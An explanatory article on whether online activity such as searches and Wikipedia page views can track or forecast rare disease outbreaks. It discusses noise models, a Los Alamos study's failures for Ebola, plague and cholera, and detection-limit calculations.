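# When public interest hides the event: judging whether online activity can track or forecast rare outbreaks

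## What online activity measures and where the noise comes from

Digital disease surveillance is the use of online activity to estimate how many people have a disease, or soon will. It relies on digital traces, the records left by searches, page views and posts, which platforms usually count by the day or week. *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction* (McClymont, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies that used data from Google and Baidu searches, Wikipedia, Twitter and Weibo, all concerning influenza, dengue or COVID-19. The main advantages of such data are speed and low cost. An official count has to wait until patients see a doctor, a laboratory runs its tests and the reports reach a health ministry, while a search is logged at once. The best-known attempt, Google Flu Trends, closed in 2015 after its estimates had been badly wrong in several situations.

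Rare outbreaks are harder to track or forecast from online activity than influenza, dengue and COVID-19, which infect very large numbers of people. Plague or rabies may infect a handful of people in a country where millions know the name and are curious about it, and search counts include both curious people and those who are sick.

### From a case to a trace

A case leaves a trace online only after several steps, and some cases are lost at each one. The infection has to cause symptoms that the patient, a relative or a neighbour notices. About half of influenza infections cause none, according to Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2018) in *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*. The person who notices the illness needs internet access, which McClymont and colleagues describe as still limited in low- and middle-income countries, above all in rural areas. That person then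 has to search, read or post about the illness on the platform whose counts the researcher holds.

The share of patients who search for their symptoms before diagnosis varies widely between conditions. In *Assessment of the Frequency of Online Searches for Symptoms Before Diagnosis*, Hochberg, Allon and Yom-Tov (2020) used a year of American Bing queries to identify 12,367 people who had typed something like "I have" or "diagnosed with" and the name of one of 20 conditions. About 15.5% of them had searched for the symptoms earlier. The share ranged from 1.8% for cellulitis, a skin infection, to 30.8% for coronary heart disease, and it was higher where more time passed between the first symptom search and the diagnosis. Most of the 20 conditions are not infectious, so the average does not carry over to an outbreak. The variation is more useful, because it shows that no single rate can convert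 numbers of patients into numbers of searches.

Other methods give different numbers. In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, a 2019 study of 300 newly ill emergency patients, 45.7% said they had looked up their symptoms before coming in. These patients were young (the median age was 33), nearly all owned a smartphone, and they were reporting from memory on any search engine, so it is not surprising that the figure is higher than the one from Bing's logs. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which 103 emergency patients shared their Google histories. Health made up about 6% of their searches overall and 15% in the week before the visit. Illness visibly changes what an individual searches for, but surveillance has to detect that change in totals that include everyone else's searches.

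People who are not ill also search for information about an outbreak. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, separate two routes to the same query, using loss of smell as their example. On the symptom-led route, a person catches COVID-19, loses the sense of smell, searches for it, takes a test and only then enters the official count. On the attention-led route, reported cases rise, newspapers cover the unusual symptom, and healthy people look it up. Earlier studies found that smell-related searches ran one to three weeks ahead of cases in some countries and periods, and alongside or behind them in others, especially after heavy media coverage. Velichko and Mahmoud consider these findings compatible because both routes can operate at once. A query for "loss of smell" looks the same whichever route produced it,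 which makes the search series hard to interpret.

### Training on official counts

A thousand searches is not a number of patients. To get from one to the other, researchers take a past period for which they have both the traces and the official figures, and fit a statistical model that reproduces the official figures from the traces. Priedhorsky and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The researchers first throw out almost everything, because nearly all online activity has nothing to do with the disease; from Wikipedia's 40 million articles they might keep tens or hundreds, choosing by subject or by correlation with past cases. They then run a regression on what remains:

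y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

Here y is the official incidence (new cases in a population during a period), each x is the weekly count for one article or search term, and the β values are the weights that give the best fit. With these weights, researchers can use this week's counts to estimate incidence before the official figure arrives. For influenza in the United States, that saves one or two weeks. Where official reporting lags by months or a whole season, it could save much more.

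An estimate of this kind is a nowcast, meaning that it estimates the present value of something whose official figure has not been published yet. A forecast estimates a future value. It needs a further assumption about how the epidemic will develop, because people searching today are, at best, already ill, and next month's patients have not searched for anything yet. Velichko and Mahmoud cite several studies in which search data helped less as the forecast reached further ahead, including one on American hospital admissions one and two weeks out. But when Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2020) forecast COVID-19 deaths in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, searches helped about as much at 14 days as at 7. This may be because deaths trail infections by weeks, so many of the people who would die within a fortnight were already ill when the forecast was made.

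Researchers can also apply a model fitted in one place to another that has no usable case counts. Lampos and colleagues fitted models to Italy's confirmed COVID-19 cases in early 2020, matched the Italian symptom queries to equivalents in other languages, and applied the weights to seven other countries. In five of them, the estimated peak came roughly two to three weeks before the peak in confirmed cases. It is hard to tell whether this was early warning, because testing was patchy and nobody knew the real number of infections. The transferred models also carried over the quirks of Italian case reporting. Priedhorsky and colleagues describe the same problem across the whole field, where a model fitted to biased official data will give biased estimates.

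Training a model over many seasons does filter out some of the noise from curiosity, because a search term that fluctuates while cases stay flat receives little weight. Influenza provides another season of data every year. Lampos and colleagues noted that COVID-19 had no such history in 2020, and a disease that appears once a decade in a given country may never have one.

### The count as a sum

Priedhorsky and colleagues, most of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory, first posted their framework in 2017. They borrowed its structure from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The true incidence is a message; people and websites encode it as traces; noise joins it on the way; the statistical model decodes the result. For any one series in any one week,

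x = u + δ + ε

where x is the count that the platform reports, u is case-driven activity, δ is systematic noise and ε is random noise. Only x is observable.

Suppose 200 people in a country catch a rare disease in one week, and one in five of them opens the encyclopedia article about it once, so u is 40. Students, travellers and people who have just watched a film about the disease open the article 1,000 times, so δ is 1,000. These views would occur even if nobody were ill. The count also varies by chance, because some people who might have looked on Sunday look on Monday instead. In this week that variation, ε, is +12, so the platform reports 1,052 views.

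Suppose the analyst has an unfair advantage and knows from past data both the usual 1,000 background views and the one-in-five viewing rate. The analyst can then estimate cases by subtracting 1,000 from each count and multiplying the result by five. The table shows how well this rule works for the rare disease and for one with a hundred times as many cases.

| Invented week | True cases | u | δ | ε | x | Estimated cases |
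|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease, quiet week | 200 | 40 | 1,000 | +12 | 1,052 | 260 |
| Rare disease, cases double | 400 | 80 | 1,000 | −25 | 1,055 | 275 |
| Rare disease, heavy news | 200 | 40 | 3,000 | +12 | 3,052 | 10,260 |
| Common disease, quiet week | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | +12 | 5,012 | 20,060 |
| Common disease, cases double | 40,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | −25 | 8,975 | 39,875 |
| Common disease, heavy news | 20,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | +12 | 7,012 | 30,060 |

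People behave the same way in both halves of the table, and the analyst uses the same rule. For the common disease, the rule's estimate is nearly exact in quiet weeks and 50% too high in a week of heavy news. For the rare disease, the rule almost entirely misses a doubling of cases, and during a burst of publicity it overestimates the number of patients by ten thousand.

### Four ways a series can mislead

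Priedhorsky and colleagues derive four kinds of failure from the equation.

**The signal is too small.** Either u is zero or it is much smaller than the noise. The Los Alamos group gives the example of rabies. The United States had two cases in 2013, while readers requested the English Wikipedia article "Rabies" 1.6 million times. A close fit to past data doesn't rule out this problem, because fitting finds correlation of any kind. For example, searches about basketball can "predict" influenza because the basketball season roughly coincides with the American flu season. The group calls the share of a series that comes from noise its deceptiveness.

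**The sampling bias is constant.** Internet users differ from the whole population in age, income and other ways, and McClymont and colleagues warn that the age divide on social media may lead to missed cases. This kind of bias adds the same amount to δ every week, and regression handles it fairly well. The constant β₀ absorbs a steady background, as subtracting 1,000 does in the table, and the weights correct for over-represented groups. The estimates then have roughly the same bias as the official data. A very large steady background still does some harm, because random variation tends to grow with the size of a count and can hide a few dozen case-driven views.

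**The amount of online activity per case changes over time.** The same 200 patients might produce 40 views one year and 20 a few years later. Growth in a platform's users raises the number, as do search engines that suggest flu-related queries as people type. AI chatbots may now be lowering it. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled US adults in February and March and found that 68% had used a search engine for health information in the past year and 32% had used a chatbot. A second KFF (2026) poll, published in June, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years before. Neither poll shows how many people have stopped searching, since many will use both. But questions asked only of a chatbot don't appear in search counts, and McClymont and colleagues expect chatbots to answer questions that would once have led readers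 to a website.

**The noise itself changes.** Here δ changes from week to week for reasons unrelated to the number of sick people, usually because of the news. Priedhorsky and colleagues call this perhaps the most pernicious problem for internet surveillance. *Learning from pandemics* (2021) reports that American searches for "flu" during the 2009 pandemic had a correlation of 0.85 with media reports but only 0.27 with cases. For searches for "Covid-19" in Spain in 2020, the correlations were 0.44 and −0.03. These correlations cannot prove that news coverage caused the searches, but it is hard to see what else would make searches follow media reports so much more closely than cases.

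Online activity tracks rare outbreaks poorly mainly because the signal is small and the noise changes. In the invented example, if patients become half as likely to open the article, the count for the rare disease falls by 20 views out of 1,052, too few to notice, while one week of heavy news adds 2,000. A shift in patients' habits matters far more for influenza, where patients generate much of the count.

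The two problems also tend to occur together. A few cases of a feared disease make news because they are rare, so public curiosity rises in the same weeks as the cases. A model fitted to such an outbreak can look accurate when it is actually tracking news coverage, and it will fail the next time journalists pay more or less attention.

### Why clinics and laboratories suffer less

Clinical surveillance has noise too, but health authorities designed it to count cases. In the American influenza system, ILInet, about 2,800 clinics report each week how many patients they saw and how many of those had an influenza-like illness. Someone who is only curious about flu isn't counted among the ill. ILInet counts people with a diagnosis, whereas online data count searches or page views, and one anxious reader can produce a dozen of those in an evening. ILInet also needs only a weighted average of the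 clinics' figures, without having to work out which of 40 million articles relate to influenza.

For rare diseases, health authorities require every provider who sees a case to report it, instead of relying on a sample of clinics. A sample would very likely miss two cases of rabies in a country the size of the United States. With mandatory reporting, the record shows two cases regardless of how many people are reading about rabies that year.

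Clinics miss people who stay at home, and clinic patients tend to be sicker than the general population. Case definitions change over the years. Publicity can also change who seeks care. Some scholars believe, for example, that the actress Angelina Jolie's account of her preventive mastectomy changed which women sought genetic tests for breast cancer risk. Priedhorsky and colleagues regard such noise in clinical data as mostly a nuisance that seldom leads to misleading conclusions. The larger weaknesses of clinical data are delay and limited reach, which are the reason to look online. McClymont and colleagues note that digital traces can come from people with mild illness and from younger people who rarely see a doctor, whom a clinic would not count.

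## What a lost signal looks like: Ebola, plague and cholera on Wikipedia

In *Global Disease Monitoring and Forecasting with Wikipedia*, Generous, Fairchild and colleagues (2014) at Los Alamos tried to estimate the incidence of seven diseases from Wikipedia page views. The team included Reid Priedhorsky, who later led the work on deceptiveness. They tested 14 pairs of a disease and a country, and reported useful estimates for eight and failures for six. Three of the failures were Ebola in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), plague in the United States, and cholera in Haiti. In each case, the team suspected that page views from readers with no connection to the outbreak had masked those from people who had encountered the disease.

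### How the study worked

Wikipedia suited the purpose because anyone could download its complete request logs, while Google offered outsiders only a limited view of its searches. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had published hourly request counts for every article in every language since December 2007. The team used logs from March 2010 to February 2014, with about three years for each pair. They divided each article's requests by all requests to the same language edition in the same hour, so that a general rise in Wikipedia use would not look like a rise in interest in influenza.

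The logs did not record where readers were, so the team used language as a proxy for country. This is reasonable for Thai, since a strong majority of Thai speakers live in Thailand. Portuguese and English are spoken in many countries, so for those languages the team relied partly on where the disease occurs. They assumed that Brazil was the only Portuguese-speaking country with dengue and the United States the only English-speaking country with plague. This indicates where the patients are but not where other readers are, so a student in London who opens the article on plague adds to the same count as a patient in New Mexico.

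For each pair, the team then followed the same procedure:

1. They started from the English article on the disease and listed the articles it linked to on symptoms, pathogens, treatments and similar subjects. For influenza the list included "Amantadine", an antiviral drug, but left out "2009 flu pandemic".
2. They followed Wikipedia's own links to the matching articles in the target language.
3. They added up the hourly views by day, week or month, to match the official case counts.
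4. They correlated each article's views with the official counts and kept the ten articles with the strongest correlations, positive or negative.
5. They fitted a linear regression that estimated cases from those ten articles.

They repeated this with the page views shifted by every number of days from 28 back to 28 forward, which gave 57 models for each pair. The model with no shift is a nowcast, and one that matches page views to the cases a week later is a seven-day forecast.

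The table lists the results, ordered by how well the nowcast fitted. Fit is measured by r², the share of the variation in the official series that the fitted model reproduces. An r² of 1 means the model matches every official figure, and 0 means it does no better than a flat line at the average. In the best-fit column, a positive shift is a forecast and a negative shift is an estimate of past cases.

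| Disease and country | Wikipedia edition | Official data | Nowcast r² | Best r² (shift in days) | Team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, United States | English | Weekly | 0.89 | 0.91 (+5) | Success |
| Dengue, Brazil | Portuguese | Weekly | 0.85 | 0.86 (−3) | Success |
| Influenza, Japan | Japanese | Weekly | 0.82 | 0.92 (+8) | Success |
| Influenza, Poland | Polish | Weekly | 0.81 | 0.89 (+12) | Success |
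| Influenza, Thailand | Thai | Weekly | 0.79 | 0.80 (−2) | Success |
| Tuberculosis, Thailand | Thai | Monthly | 0.68 | 0.69 (+9) | Success |
| Tuberculosis, China | Chinese | Monthly | 0.66 | 0.78 (−9) | Success |
| HIV/AIDS, China | Chinese | Monthly | 0.62 | 0.63 (−1) | Failure: official data |
| Dengue, Thailand | Thai | Monthly | 0.55 | 0.74 (+28) | Success |
| Cholera, Haiti | French | Daily | 0.45 | 0.50 (+26) | Failure: signal-to-noise |
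| Tuberculosis, Norway | Norwegian | Monthly | 0.31 | 0.48 (+20) | Failure: official data |
| Plague, United States | English | Weekly | 0.23 | 0.23 (0) | Failure: signal-to-noise |
| HIV/AIDS, Japan | Japanese | Weekly | 0.15 | 0.22 (+9) | Failure: official data |
| Ebola, Uganda and DRC | English | Daily | 0.02 | 0.14 (+5) | Failure: signal-to-noise |

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the activity driven by cases with the activity driven by everything else. No r² cutoff separates the successes from the failures, since the team counted HIV in China as a failure at 0.62 and dengue in Thailand as a success at 0.55.

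### Influenza and dengue

The model for influenza in the United States fitted best, which surprised the team because people all over the world read the English edition. They suggested this was because Americans use the internet heavily and other countries in the Northern Hemisphere have their flu seasons at about the same time. If the second reason is right, page views from British readers with flu in January improve the American model, because those views rise and fall with American cases too. For an Ebola article, almost all page views from outside the affected region add noise.

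Dengue in Brazil had a different advantage. If the other Portuguese-speaking countries had no dengue, traffic from their readers was unlikely to rise and fall with a separate outbreak. The model followed Brazil's epidemics with an r² of 0.85, although its estimates fluctuated more than the official figures because the regression carried over noise in the traffic to the ten articles.

Neither result proves that the readers were patients. The models for both diseases also fitted future cases, for which the team considered several explanations. People might look up influenza simply because it is winter, but that alone would not explain why the models also captured seasons of very different severity. News coverage might send people to the articles. The explanation most useful for forecasting is that people read about flu when a relative or colleague has it, a few days before they fall ill themselves.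 The study could not tell these explanations apart, and its forecasting result has not held up well. *Measuring Global Disease with Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues, 2017), from the same group, reported "very little forecasting value" across thousands of further models.

### Ebola in Uganda and the DRC

Ebola gave the worst result of the 14, which Generous and colleagues called "a completely useless model". The nowcast had an r² of 0.02, and the best of the 57 alignments reached only 0.14.

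The official series ran from 2011 to 2013, when a major outbreak of Ebola meant tens of cases. Few of the people who saw those cases could have added to Wikipedia's page views, because internet connections were poor in the countries where the disease was active. Readers elsewhere were interested in Ebola whether or not there was an outbreak. Their page views rose in midweek and fell at weekends, a weekly cycle that is common in online activity and unrelated to how Ebola spreads.

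The choice of edition made matters worse. The team used the English edition for both countries, but the official language of the DRC is French. English was the sensible choice for Uganda, but readers there made up very little of the English edition's audience. *WikiLingDiv* (Essfors and Baumann, 2026) compiled Wikipedia views by country and language from 2015 to 2024. The United States supplied 22.5% of views across all languages, and no African country was among the top ten. These figures are later than the outbreaks, but Uganda is unlikely to have had a larger share of Wikipedia's readers in 2011.

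Patients may also not look up Ebola because they do not suspect they have it. Fierce Healthcare's *Wikipedia tracking helps with disease prediction* quotes Heidi Larson of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine on the West African epidemic, which health authorities identified as Ebola in March 2014, just after the study's data ended. Larson doubted that people there would have searched for Ebola at first, since they had never had it before. Someone with an unexplained fever might read about malaria instead, and those page views would be indistinguishable from views prompted by far more common illnesses.

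The West African Ebola epidemic had far more cases than the outbreaks in the study, which should have strengthened the signal, but it also became one of the biggest news stories in the world. In *Wikidemiology*, an article in Los Alamos's laboratory magazine, Hutterer (2015) expected web traffic about Ebola to follow media coverage and internet access, while infections were concentrated in places with little of either.

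### Plague in the United States

Poor internet access cannot explain the failure for plague. Americans had good access, and patients or their relatives could easily have opened the article, but there were very few patients. Over three years, the official count never exceeded three cases in a week.

The number of other readers does not fall in proportion to the number of patients. *Wikipedia and Medicine*, a study of the encyclopedia's health articles, found that English articles carrying a disease information box averaged 189,351 views in 2013, or about 3,600 a week. Plague is better known than most diseases, so its article probably had more. Views from three patients and their families would be unlikely to show up in a count of that size.

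The r² for plague was 0.23, well above the figure for Ebola. Ten articles chosen for their correlation with a series will reproduce part of it by chance, so this is not evidence of even a weak usable signal. When the team shifted the page views by a week, the r² for plague fell to 0.03, while the r² for the American influenza model went from 0.89 to 0.90.

That comparison is weaker evidence against the page views than it seems. Influenza rises and falls over months, so case counts are similar from one week to the next, while isolated plague cases stop matching the page views after even a small shift in time. The original match could have been a coincidence, or news of the cases could have prompted the page views, which would then have followed a report the health department already had.

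### Cholera in Haiti

Haiti's official case count peaked at 4,200 in a single day. If even a modest share of those patients had looked up the disease, they would have outnumbered the other readers of most medical articles. An analyst who checked only the number of cases would have expected this model to work.

Hardly any of those patients could look up cholera online. Generous and colleagues point out that internet access in Haiti was already poor before the 2010 earthquake. The outbreak was also a major story worldwide, so many people in no danger from it read about cholera. The team had to use the French edition of Wikipedia, which also serves France and much of West Africa, while most people in Haiti speak Haitian Creole.

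The logs probably missed some of the few Haitians who did read about cholera on Wikipedia. *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third* (The ed17 and Tony1, 2014) reported that the raw counts for individual articles left out views on the mobile site, which made up 31.6% of views of the English edition in August 2014. The omission was likely to be larger in poorer countries, where many people go online only by phone. Generous and colleagues used these raw logs and do not mention the gap. If it affected their data too, their counts left out Haitians who read the article on the mobile site.

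Of the three lost signals, cholera is the easiest to mistake for a success, because its r² was 0.45. But the fit changed little with timing. The r² was 0.39 for cases one week ahead, 0.41 for two weeks and 0.48 for four, whereas a model that tracked new illnesses should fit noticeably better at some delays than at others. One possible reason is that a large outbreak and its news coverage tend to fade over the same months, so a model can reach a moderate r² from that shared decline alone. The study did not include news coverage in the regression, so it cannot confirm this.

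Other online sources may have done better in Haiti. Generous and colleagues cite earlier work by Chunara, Andrews and Brownstein, who used social media and news reports to estimate the early course of the same epidemic. Journalists in the country can report cases even when the patients are offline, but their reports would not make Wikipedia page views track the outbreak when most of the readers are abroad.

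Each signal would have needed a different change to recover it. More internet access in Haiti might have been enough for cholera, because there were thousands of cases a day. It would not have helped with plague, because nearly everyone in the affected area was already online. For Ebola, even if every household in the affected districts had been connected, the tens of patients would have been too few to noticeably change worldwide readership.

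### When the official figures are the problem

The other three failures look similar in the table, but we can learn little from them about the page views. For HIV in Japan, HIV in China and tuberculosis in Norway, the team found no meaningful pattern in the official data for a model to reproduce.

The definition of r² explains how this lowers the score:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the official figures and their average)

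Suppose a country has 100 new infections every month, but the reported figure varies between 90 and 110 because of delays and chance. A model that estimates 100 every month is exactly right, but its r² is zero because all the variation in the official series is noise and the model reproduces none of it. A model that had no information about the disease and repeated the average would also score zero.

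Japan's HIV figures stayed almost flat for three years. The model followed the flat trend fairly well, yet r² was only 0.15. Even a perfect estimate from Wikipedia would have been of little use to a health ministry, because the figures barely changed. Tuberculosis figures in Norway were also essentially flat, though quite noisy, and r² was 0.31.

The model for HIV in China had the opposite problem. The monthly figures varied by a factor of two or more, and the model reproduced much of that variation, with an r² of 0.62, but the team rejected it because the ups and downs made little epidemiological sense. HIV spreads slowly and can go unnoticed for years. In an article for Disease Daily, members of the team explained that with such a long incubation period, variation in the reported figures probably does not reflect how many people are being infected. A model that matches those figures is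 either tracking changes in reporting or matching noise in the Wikipedia data to noise in the figures.

An analyst can check for this problem before downloading any page views by plotting the official series alone. The plot should show at least one rise or fall that is clearly larger than the ordinary scatter and that an epidemiologist would recognise as a change in the disease. If there is none, the comparison cannot test the online data, and a low r² does not prove that patients leave no traces online. Generous and colleagues thought that slow diseases might show usable patterns over more than three years, though some language editions of Wikipedia had barely existed for longer than that.

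If the official series shows a clear outbreak and the estimate misses it, the next step is to examine the page views. A regular weekly rhythm that continues through the outbreak, as in the Ebola series, suggests a steady audience of outsiders. Plague is harder to judge because its official count never exceeds three, which is hardly a pattern. But reporting was mandatory, so a rise from zero to three was a real change, and the weakness in the comparison was that the page views could not show it.

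The official data can also be too infrequent. Quarterly influenza figures would reduce a whole epidemic to one or two data points. The team expected models to perform poorly on such data, but none of the 14 pairs had this problem.

### How far to trust the verdicts

The team reported sorting the models into successes and failures by eye, because they had found that r² alone was not enough to judge a fit. They counted the model for tuberculosis in China, with an r² of 0.66, as a success because it matched the high baseline and three modest peaks, though they doubted that it gave useful information from month to month. They counted the model for HIV in China as a failure, although its r² was almost the same. Another group could reasonably have put both models in the same category.

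A more serious weakness is that the team measured each model's fit on the data they had used to build it. They chose the ten articles by correlation with the full official series, fitted the weights to that series and then calculated r² on it, without keeping back a later year as a test. This inflates r² for every model, especially those with monthly data, because ten weights can easily be fitted to only 36 or 37 official figures.

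Scoring the models on the same data used to fit them inflates r², so the failures are more convincing than the successes. An r² of 0.89 may shrink on next year's data, but a model that reaches only 0.02 on the data used to fit it is unlikely to do better on new data. A wider search, which the team recommended, might still have found better articles than the few dozen candidates they listed by hand for each disease.

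Record-keeping also affected some of the scores. Thai editors renamed the dengue article in July 2013, and almost all its recorded traffic moved to the new title within days, although readers had not changed their behaviour. The nowcast r² for dengue in Thailand was 0.55 with traffic from one title and 0.65 with traffic from both titles added together.

Few researchers have restudied places like Haiti or Uganda with better data. Alibudbud (2023), in *Wikipedia page views for health research*, found 29 health studies that used page views, only six of which tried to monitor or forecast something. Most of the 29 came from high-income countries. Alibudbud searched two databases and will have missed some work, but found no sign of a large body of evidence on outbreaks where few people are online.

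Wikimedia has since supplied some of the missing locations by publishing daily views by article and country, starting in June 2023, as Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues (2023) describe in *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees*. The records go back to July 2015, too late for the outbreaks in the 2014 study. For a common disease in a large country, analysts can use them to exclude foreign readers instead of using an article's language to guess where its readers are.

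Wikipedia's country-level view counts help much less with a small outbreak. To protect readers, Wikimedia adds random noise to each count, with a standard deviation of about 18 views in the current data, and then deletes any result below 90. This privacy threshold was 450 views for most of 2017 to early 2023, and 3,500 before that. Wikimedia also withholds data for some countries where it considers publication too dangerous for readers. If 40 people in a country the data cover opened the Ebola article on the first day of an outbreak, the published file would almost certainly show no entry for them.

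## Estimating how many traces the event could produce

An analyst could have predicted the failures for Ebola and American plague with a short multiplication, before downloading any page views:

expected case-driven traces = cases × share who are online × traces per case

"Traces per case" is the number of searches, views and posts that one case prompts on the platform, whether from the patient or from relatives, neighbours, nurses or anyone else who has seen the illness. The analyst multiplies this number by the number of cases in the largest plausible outbreak and compares the result with how much the series usually changes from week to week. If the result is far smaller, no model is likely to detect the outbreak from that series.

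Priedhorsky and colleagues recommend a more formal version of this check, in which researchers model whether a method is feasible as well as test it. Researchers would decide how much error they can accept, work out how accurate the inputs must be to stay within that limit, and compare the result with the accuracy of the data series they have.

Past outbreaks give a range for the number of cases, while the share of patients who are online needs a local figure. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* (Paller, Haugen and Großschädl, 2026) puts internet use at 67.1% of the world's population in 2024, but that average would be badly misleading for a place like Haiti. Assuming that one in twenty of the 4,200 cholera patients recorded there on the worst day was online, and that each of those opened the article once, that day's cases produced 210 views.

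### How many traces one case leaves

The number of traces per case is the hardest term to estimate, and the available measurements come mostly from common illnesses. *On the Ground Validation of Online Diagnosis with Twitter and Medical Records* (Bodnar, Barclay and colleagues, 2014) used Pennsylvania State University medical records of 104 people professionally diagnosed with influenza in the 2012–13 season. The team found 35 who had tweeted during the month they were ill, read all 1,609 of their tweets from those months, and counted 58 about being sick, posted by 17 people. That is about 1.7 posts per patient active on Twitter, or 0.6 per diagnosed patient. Most were students, who probably posted more than older patients would have.

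Search logs give a lower number. In the study by Hochberg and colleagues, 15.5% of Bing users looked up their symptoms before diagnosis, and they searched for each symptom 1.7 times on average. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.26 searches per patient for a given symptom. This estimate leaves out searches made after diagnosis. It also leaves out searches by most relatives, because the team discarded declarations of illness that mentioned a husband, wife, son or daughter.

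Surveys suggest much more searching. Across the studies that Paller and colleagues reviewed, between 15% and 63.3% of emergency patients had looked online before arriving. In *Prevalence and Outcomes of Web-Based Health Information Seeking for Acute Symptoms*, Aoun, Lakkis and Antoun (2020) found that 64.3% of the Lebanese adults they surveyed said they checked the internet when they had an acute symptom. But these people could have used any site, and an analyst usually has counts from only one, which may capture little of this activity. In *Monitoring influenza-like symptoms in the UK through participatory surveillance*, by Green, Mellor and colleagues (2026), volunteers reported 1,868 flu-like episodes over two winters, and fewer than 5% of these involved use of the health service's 111 line or its online services.

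Relatives and other observers add to these figures. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) found that one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions with Microsoft's chatbot concerned someone other than the user. If that ratio held elsewhere, observers would add about one trace to every six from patients. This is a guess, but a case of rabies or plague probably prompts far more traces from observers, since a whole hospital ward may look it up.

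The number also changes during an epidemic. *Attention-decay in pandemic surveillance is an emerging-disease phenomenon, not a general one* (Tufte, 2026) compares two American COVID-19 waves, in January 2022 and January 2024, that left almost the same concentration of virus in sewage. Google searches peaked 3.1 times higher in the earlier wave, and Wikipedia views 1.3 times higher. Milder illness and fading public interest may each explain part of the drop. An analyst who applied the 2022 rate of searches per infection to searches in 2024 would have badly underestimated the later wave.

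For a disease with no measurements, the practical approach is to use a number that is almost certainly too high. If the signal is still too small even with that number, the exact value doesn't matter.

### Two cases of rabies

Rabies is a good test because there were only two American cases in 2013, compared with 1.6 million views of the English Wikipedia article. That was an ordinary year, since *Vital Signs*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts American deaths from rabies at about two a year. Even if each case had led to 1,000 views, the two would account for only 2,000 views, or 0.125% of the article's traffic, and the deceptiveness of the series would be above 0.998.

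Some of the other readers do have a medical reason to open the article. According to *Human Rabies Deaths*, another CDC report, about 1.4 million people a year seek care in the United States after contact with an animal, and 100,000 of them receive preventive treatment for rabies. If one in five of the 1.4 million opened the article once, they would add 280,000 views, which is 140 times the generous allowance for the two cases. A model could not separate their views from those of patients' families, because both groups would read the same page for much the same reasons.

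People read the article all over the world, so counting only American cases leaves out some that could have produced views. CDC's *Global Rabies* puts deaths worldwide at 70,000 a year. But even if all 1.6 million views had come from patients or observers, that would be only 23 views per death. Most of these deaths must leave very few or no traces on the English Wikipedia.

Whether a few extra views can be detected depends on how much the weekly count varies when there is no outbreak. If the article had exactly 30,800 views every week (1.6 million divided by 52), an extra 50 would be obvious, even though they would be a tiny share of the traffic.

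### The detection limit

The detection limit is the smallest number of cases whose traces would stand out from ordinary variation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the background (its typical distance from its own average), and let a be the expected traces per case after allowing for the share online. The n cases add a × n traces, and an analyst who wants this rise to reach k standard deviations needs

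n = kσ / a

For a disease that is always present, n is the number of cases above the usual level. All quantities here are per week because σ comes from weekly counts.

For the rabies calculation, we assume that the year's views were spread evenly over 52 weeks, at 30,800 a week. We also assume that each case produces 50 views, all in the same week, which is generous compared with the measurements above. We take two standard deviations to be enough, so k = 2. The result then depends on σ.

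If thousands of readers open the article independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The square root of 30,800 is about 175, so the detection limit is 2 × 175 / 50, or about 7 cases a week. If public interest instead rises and falls by 10% from week to week, σ is 3,080 and the limit is 2 × 3,080 / 50, or about 123 cases a week. The 10% is also an assumption, but an analyst with the series can replace it with a value measured in weeks without an outbreak, after removing recurring patterns.

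| Traces per case (a) | Limit with random variation only | Limit with 10% variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (symptom searches on Bing) | 1,350 cases a week | 23,700 cases a week |
| 1.7 (posts by flu patients active on Twitter) | 206 | 3,620 |
| 50 (assumed) | 7 | 123 |
| 1,000 (assumed, implausibly high) | Less than 1 | 6 |

The measured rates come from other platforms and other illnesses, so the top two rows only indicate the scale. Two cases a year would be visible only in the bottom row, and only if readers' interest never rose and fell together.

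Raising k reduces false alarms but misses more outbreaks. If the background follows a normal distribution, about 2.3% of quiet weeks will exceed the mean by more than two standard deviations, which is roughly one false alarm a year. Tufte applied a similar rule to a national index of coronavirus in American wastewater. A threshold of two standard deviations above a moving average detected six of eight COVID-19 waves and gave 11 false alarms, while a threshold of three detected four waves and gave six false alarms. Online counts would have different error rates, but the same trade-off would apply.

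### Why more traffic does not help

A popular article should be a better instrument than an obscure one when readers act independently, because their individual whims tend to cancel out in a large sample. It loses this advantage when readers respond to the same film or school assignment, because the whole readership then grows or shrinks together.

Both patterns appear in real traffic. In *Fluctuations in network dynamics*, a paper from the early 2000s, Argollo de Menezes and Barabási examined daily visits to 3,000 websites over 30 days. The standard deviation of a site's daily visits was proportional to their average, across sites whose traffic differed a thousandfold. For data passing through 374 internet routers, the standard deviation grew only with the square root of the average. They reproduced both results by simulating random walkers on a network. The square-root rule held when the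 number of walkers was the same every day. When that number varied enough from day to day, every site's count rose and fell in proportion to it, which made the standard deviation proportional to the average.

Their formula for the combined variation, in simpler notation, is

σ² = c × f + (p × f)²

where f is the average count, c is a constant (1 for Poisson variation) and p is the proportional swing in everyone's interest. With p at 10%, the second term overtakes the first as soon as the average passes 100 views a week. The rabies article is far beyond that point, so almost all its variation would come from shared interest. Some of the variation in the website data was probably a weekly cycle, which an analyst could remove, so p will often be smaller than raw daily counts suggest. Posts seem to behave in the same way as visits. *Statistics of collective human behaviors observed in blog entries*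 (2009) reports Poisson variation for rare words in Japanese blogs, but a standard deviation proportional to the average for common ones.

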